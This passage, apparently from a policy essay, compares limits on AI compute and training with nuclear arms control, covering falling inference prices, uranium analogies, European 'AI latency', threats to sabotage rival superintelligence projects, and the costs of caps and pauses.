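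Falling prices also put a capability within reach of more people. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score had fallen 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. A score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. The decline was fastest soon after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to less than fivefold a year two years later.

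*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other studies, whose estimates of the yearly decline range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

The 13-fold figure measures the price of running a model, not the compute needed to train one, so it does not belong in the formula for the fixed cap. It also reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies. It matters more for the small groups of chips that an agreement would leave unmonitored, because a state or criminal group that obtained the weights of a dangerous model could do more with the same budget each year.

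### Where uranium and compute differ

The September proposal contrasts AI with uranium enrichment, which it wrongly treats as taking the same amount of work for every pound. The last step, from 60 to 90 percent, takes only about 1 percent of the work, so enrichment and AI development both get faster near the end. Negotiators could use a formula to calculate this effect for uranium in advance, but there is no formula for how much a better AI model will speed up the development of the next one.

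A model's weights are much harder to remove than uranium. When a state ships its enriched uranium abroad, inspectors can weigh what leaves and what remains, but no inspection could rule out that a company that destroyed a model's weights still has a copy on a few disks. A state that steals a copy gets the whole benefit of the original training run at once, and the owner may not notice. An agreement could therefore forbid the use of an existing model but could not reliably eliminate every copy.

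Governments also have no agreed danger line for AI like the IAEA's planning figure for uranium. AI companies write their own thresholds, and people disagree about whether they have been met. Anthropic's policy sets one at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. The company wrote in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as evidence that it already has. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

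Anthropic had invited METR in and shared confidential data, whereas rival governments would share less and have more reason to disagree. The problem may also be growing, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

The main point in favor of the comparison is that the supply of chips is concentrated, so governments could restrict it more easily than they restricted centrifuges. Existing computing power is also unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

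But an AI agreement would start at a later stage than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did. Iran had no bomb then, and inspectors had counted the centrifuges in its declared plants. An AI agreement would have to start with millions of chips that no inspector has counted and with models already used to help build their successors. These differences all favor limits on chips over limits on models, because inspectors can count and remove chips.

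### AI latency as a European policy

Some analysts recommend AI latency as a goal. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue that Europe cannot afford to compete with the most advanced American and Chinese models. They cite an estimate that an independent European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take a decade. But relying entirely on foreign models would leave Europe with no fallback if a supplier cut it off, so they want European countries to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis.

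Their model is Japan's nuclear latency. A group of willing European countries would:

- adapt leading open-weight models in a permanent laboratory, as Singapore already does
- invest in shared computing centers and data
- train people in every stage of building a model
- practice switching government services from one model to another
- agree in advance what would trigger a rapid build-up, such as sudden export restrictions

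Ward-Jackson and McBride compare the trigger to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. They add that the engineers and computing centers would be useful in peacetime too.

By Levite and Dalton's definitions, this would be hedging, because governments would keep the capability deliberately. But they would be trying to replace a lost service, not to gain the most dangerous capabilities. The policy would probably comply with an agreement that only verified how states used their chips. MIRI's draft would permit much of the preparation but not the resulting model, since even DeepSeek-V3 took more compute than the draft's cap allows.

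Other governments might still worry, because Europe would be collecting chips, data and experienced staff and planning for a sudden expansion, as would a state preparing to break out. They would have to judge Europe's intentions, as they do with Japan's plutonium. A "good enough" model also becomes more powerful every year, because it has to keep within some months of the best.

The motive resembles the fear of losing access to reactor fuel, which led governments to create the IAEA's fuel bank. Guaranteed access to advanced models might similarly reduce Europe's reasons to build its own. Such a guarantee would not satisfy a government that wanted independence for its own sake, and Europe would have little reason to trust one from Washington if it feared that Washington would cut off access.

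### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centers if these failed. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

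Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already explained in *The Manhattan Trap* why a rival might attack. They start from two assumptions that supporters of an American race to superintelligence often make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both are true, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival, because superintelligence might let the United States destroy its nuclear forces before it could retaliate. The rival might then risk a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, and it would have to do so before the project succeeded, since afterwards it could no longer win.

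Rivals could respond to a breakout with sabotage, but only if they had enough time. If a state with a million chips could finish a forbidden run in 29 days, its rivals would have to notice the run, agree on what it was and attack within weeks. A government that doubted it could do this might attack earlier, on weaker evidence, and hit a data center that was doing lawful work. A longer breakout time would make such a mistake less likely.

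Iran's experience suggests that sabotage has limits. The strikes of 2025 wrecked its known enrichment plants, but most of its 60 percent uranium probably survived, out of inspectors' sight. Large data centers are easier to find and destroy than a few truckloads of uranium, and chips take a long time to replace, but a model's weights could survive in another building or another country. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked.

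Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the others, so all should want verification. They do not recommend sabotage. They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is the weakest step in their argument, since both would use the same chips and many of the same methods. Their analysis applies only if superintelligence arrives as a sudden leap. If military power grew gradually with AI, rivals could keep up and would have less reason to attack.

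In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues propose a milder version of the threat. They would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a violator's project only if these failed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, considers nuclear arms control the right template for AI rules but a weaker guide to enforcing them, and asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not verify in China.

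### What the limits would cost

Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If that is right, a long pause would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei still wants companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing accidents and misuse can keep up.

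A strict limit on chips would affect far more than dangerous training runs. In the first illustration, keeping the run two years away meant giving up 96 percent of a million chips, and those chips could have run medical, scientific and commercial models. Governments could leave more chips in place if inspectors could make sure the chips ran only existing models. The governments would then depend on inspectors to notice quickly if a state removed the restrictions.

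The harm from limits on research would be harder to see. Better algorithms bring a dangerous model closer, but they also make useful models cheaper, so a ban on research into them would slow the 13-fold yearly fall in prices. It would also apply to scientists with no interest in superintelligence. But the alternative, repeatedly lowering the caps on chips and training, would hurt ordinary users more each year.

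A cap that froze current holdings of computing power would favor the United States, much as limits on enrichment favor countries that already have plants, while an equal cap would require the United States to give up the most. A country that stopped alone might gain little safety, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

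Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland and the AI Futures Project reply that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refuses, they want the United States to resume research as slowly as it safely can.

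Waiting periods would cost much less than either kind of cap, because customers could use a new model while its developer waited to use it for research. But inspectors would have to know what a company's own engineers were asking the model to do, which is harder to check than the number of chips in a building. A government that secretly ignored the rule would gain the faster research that the waiting period is meant to prevent.
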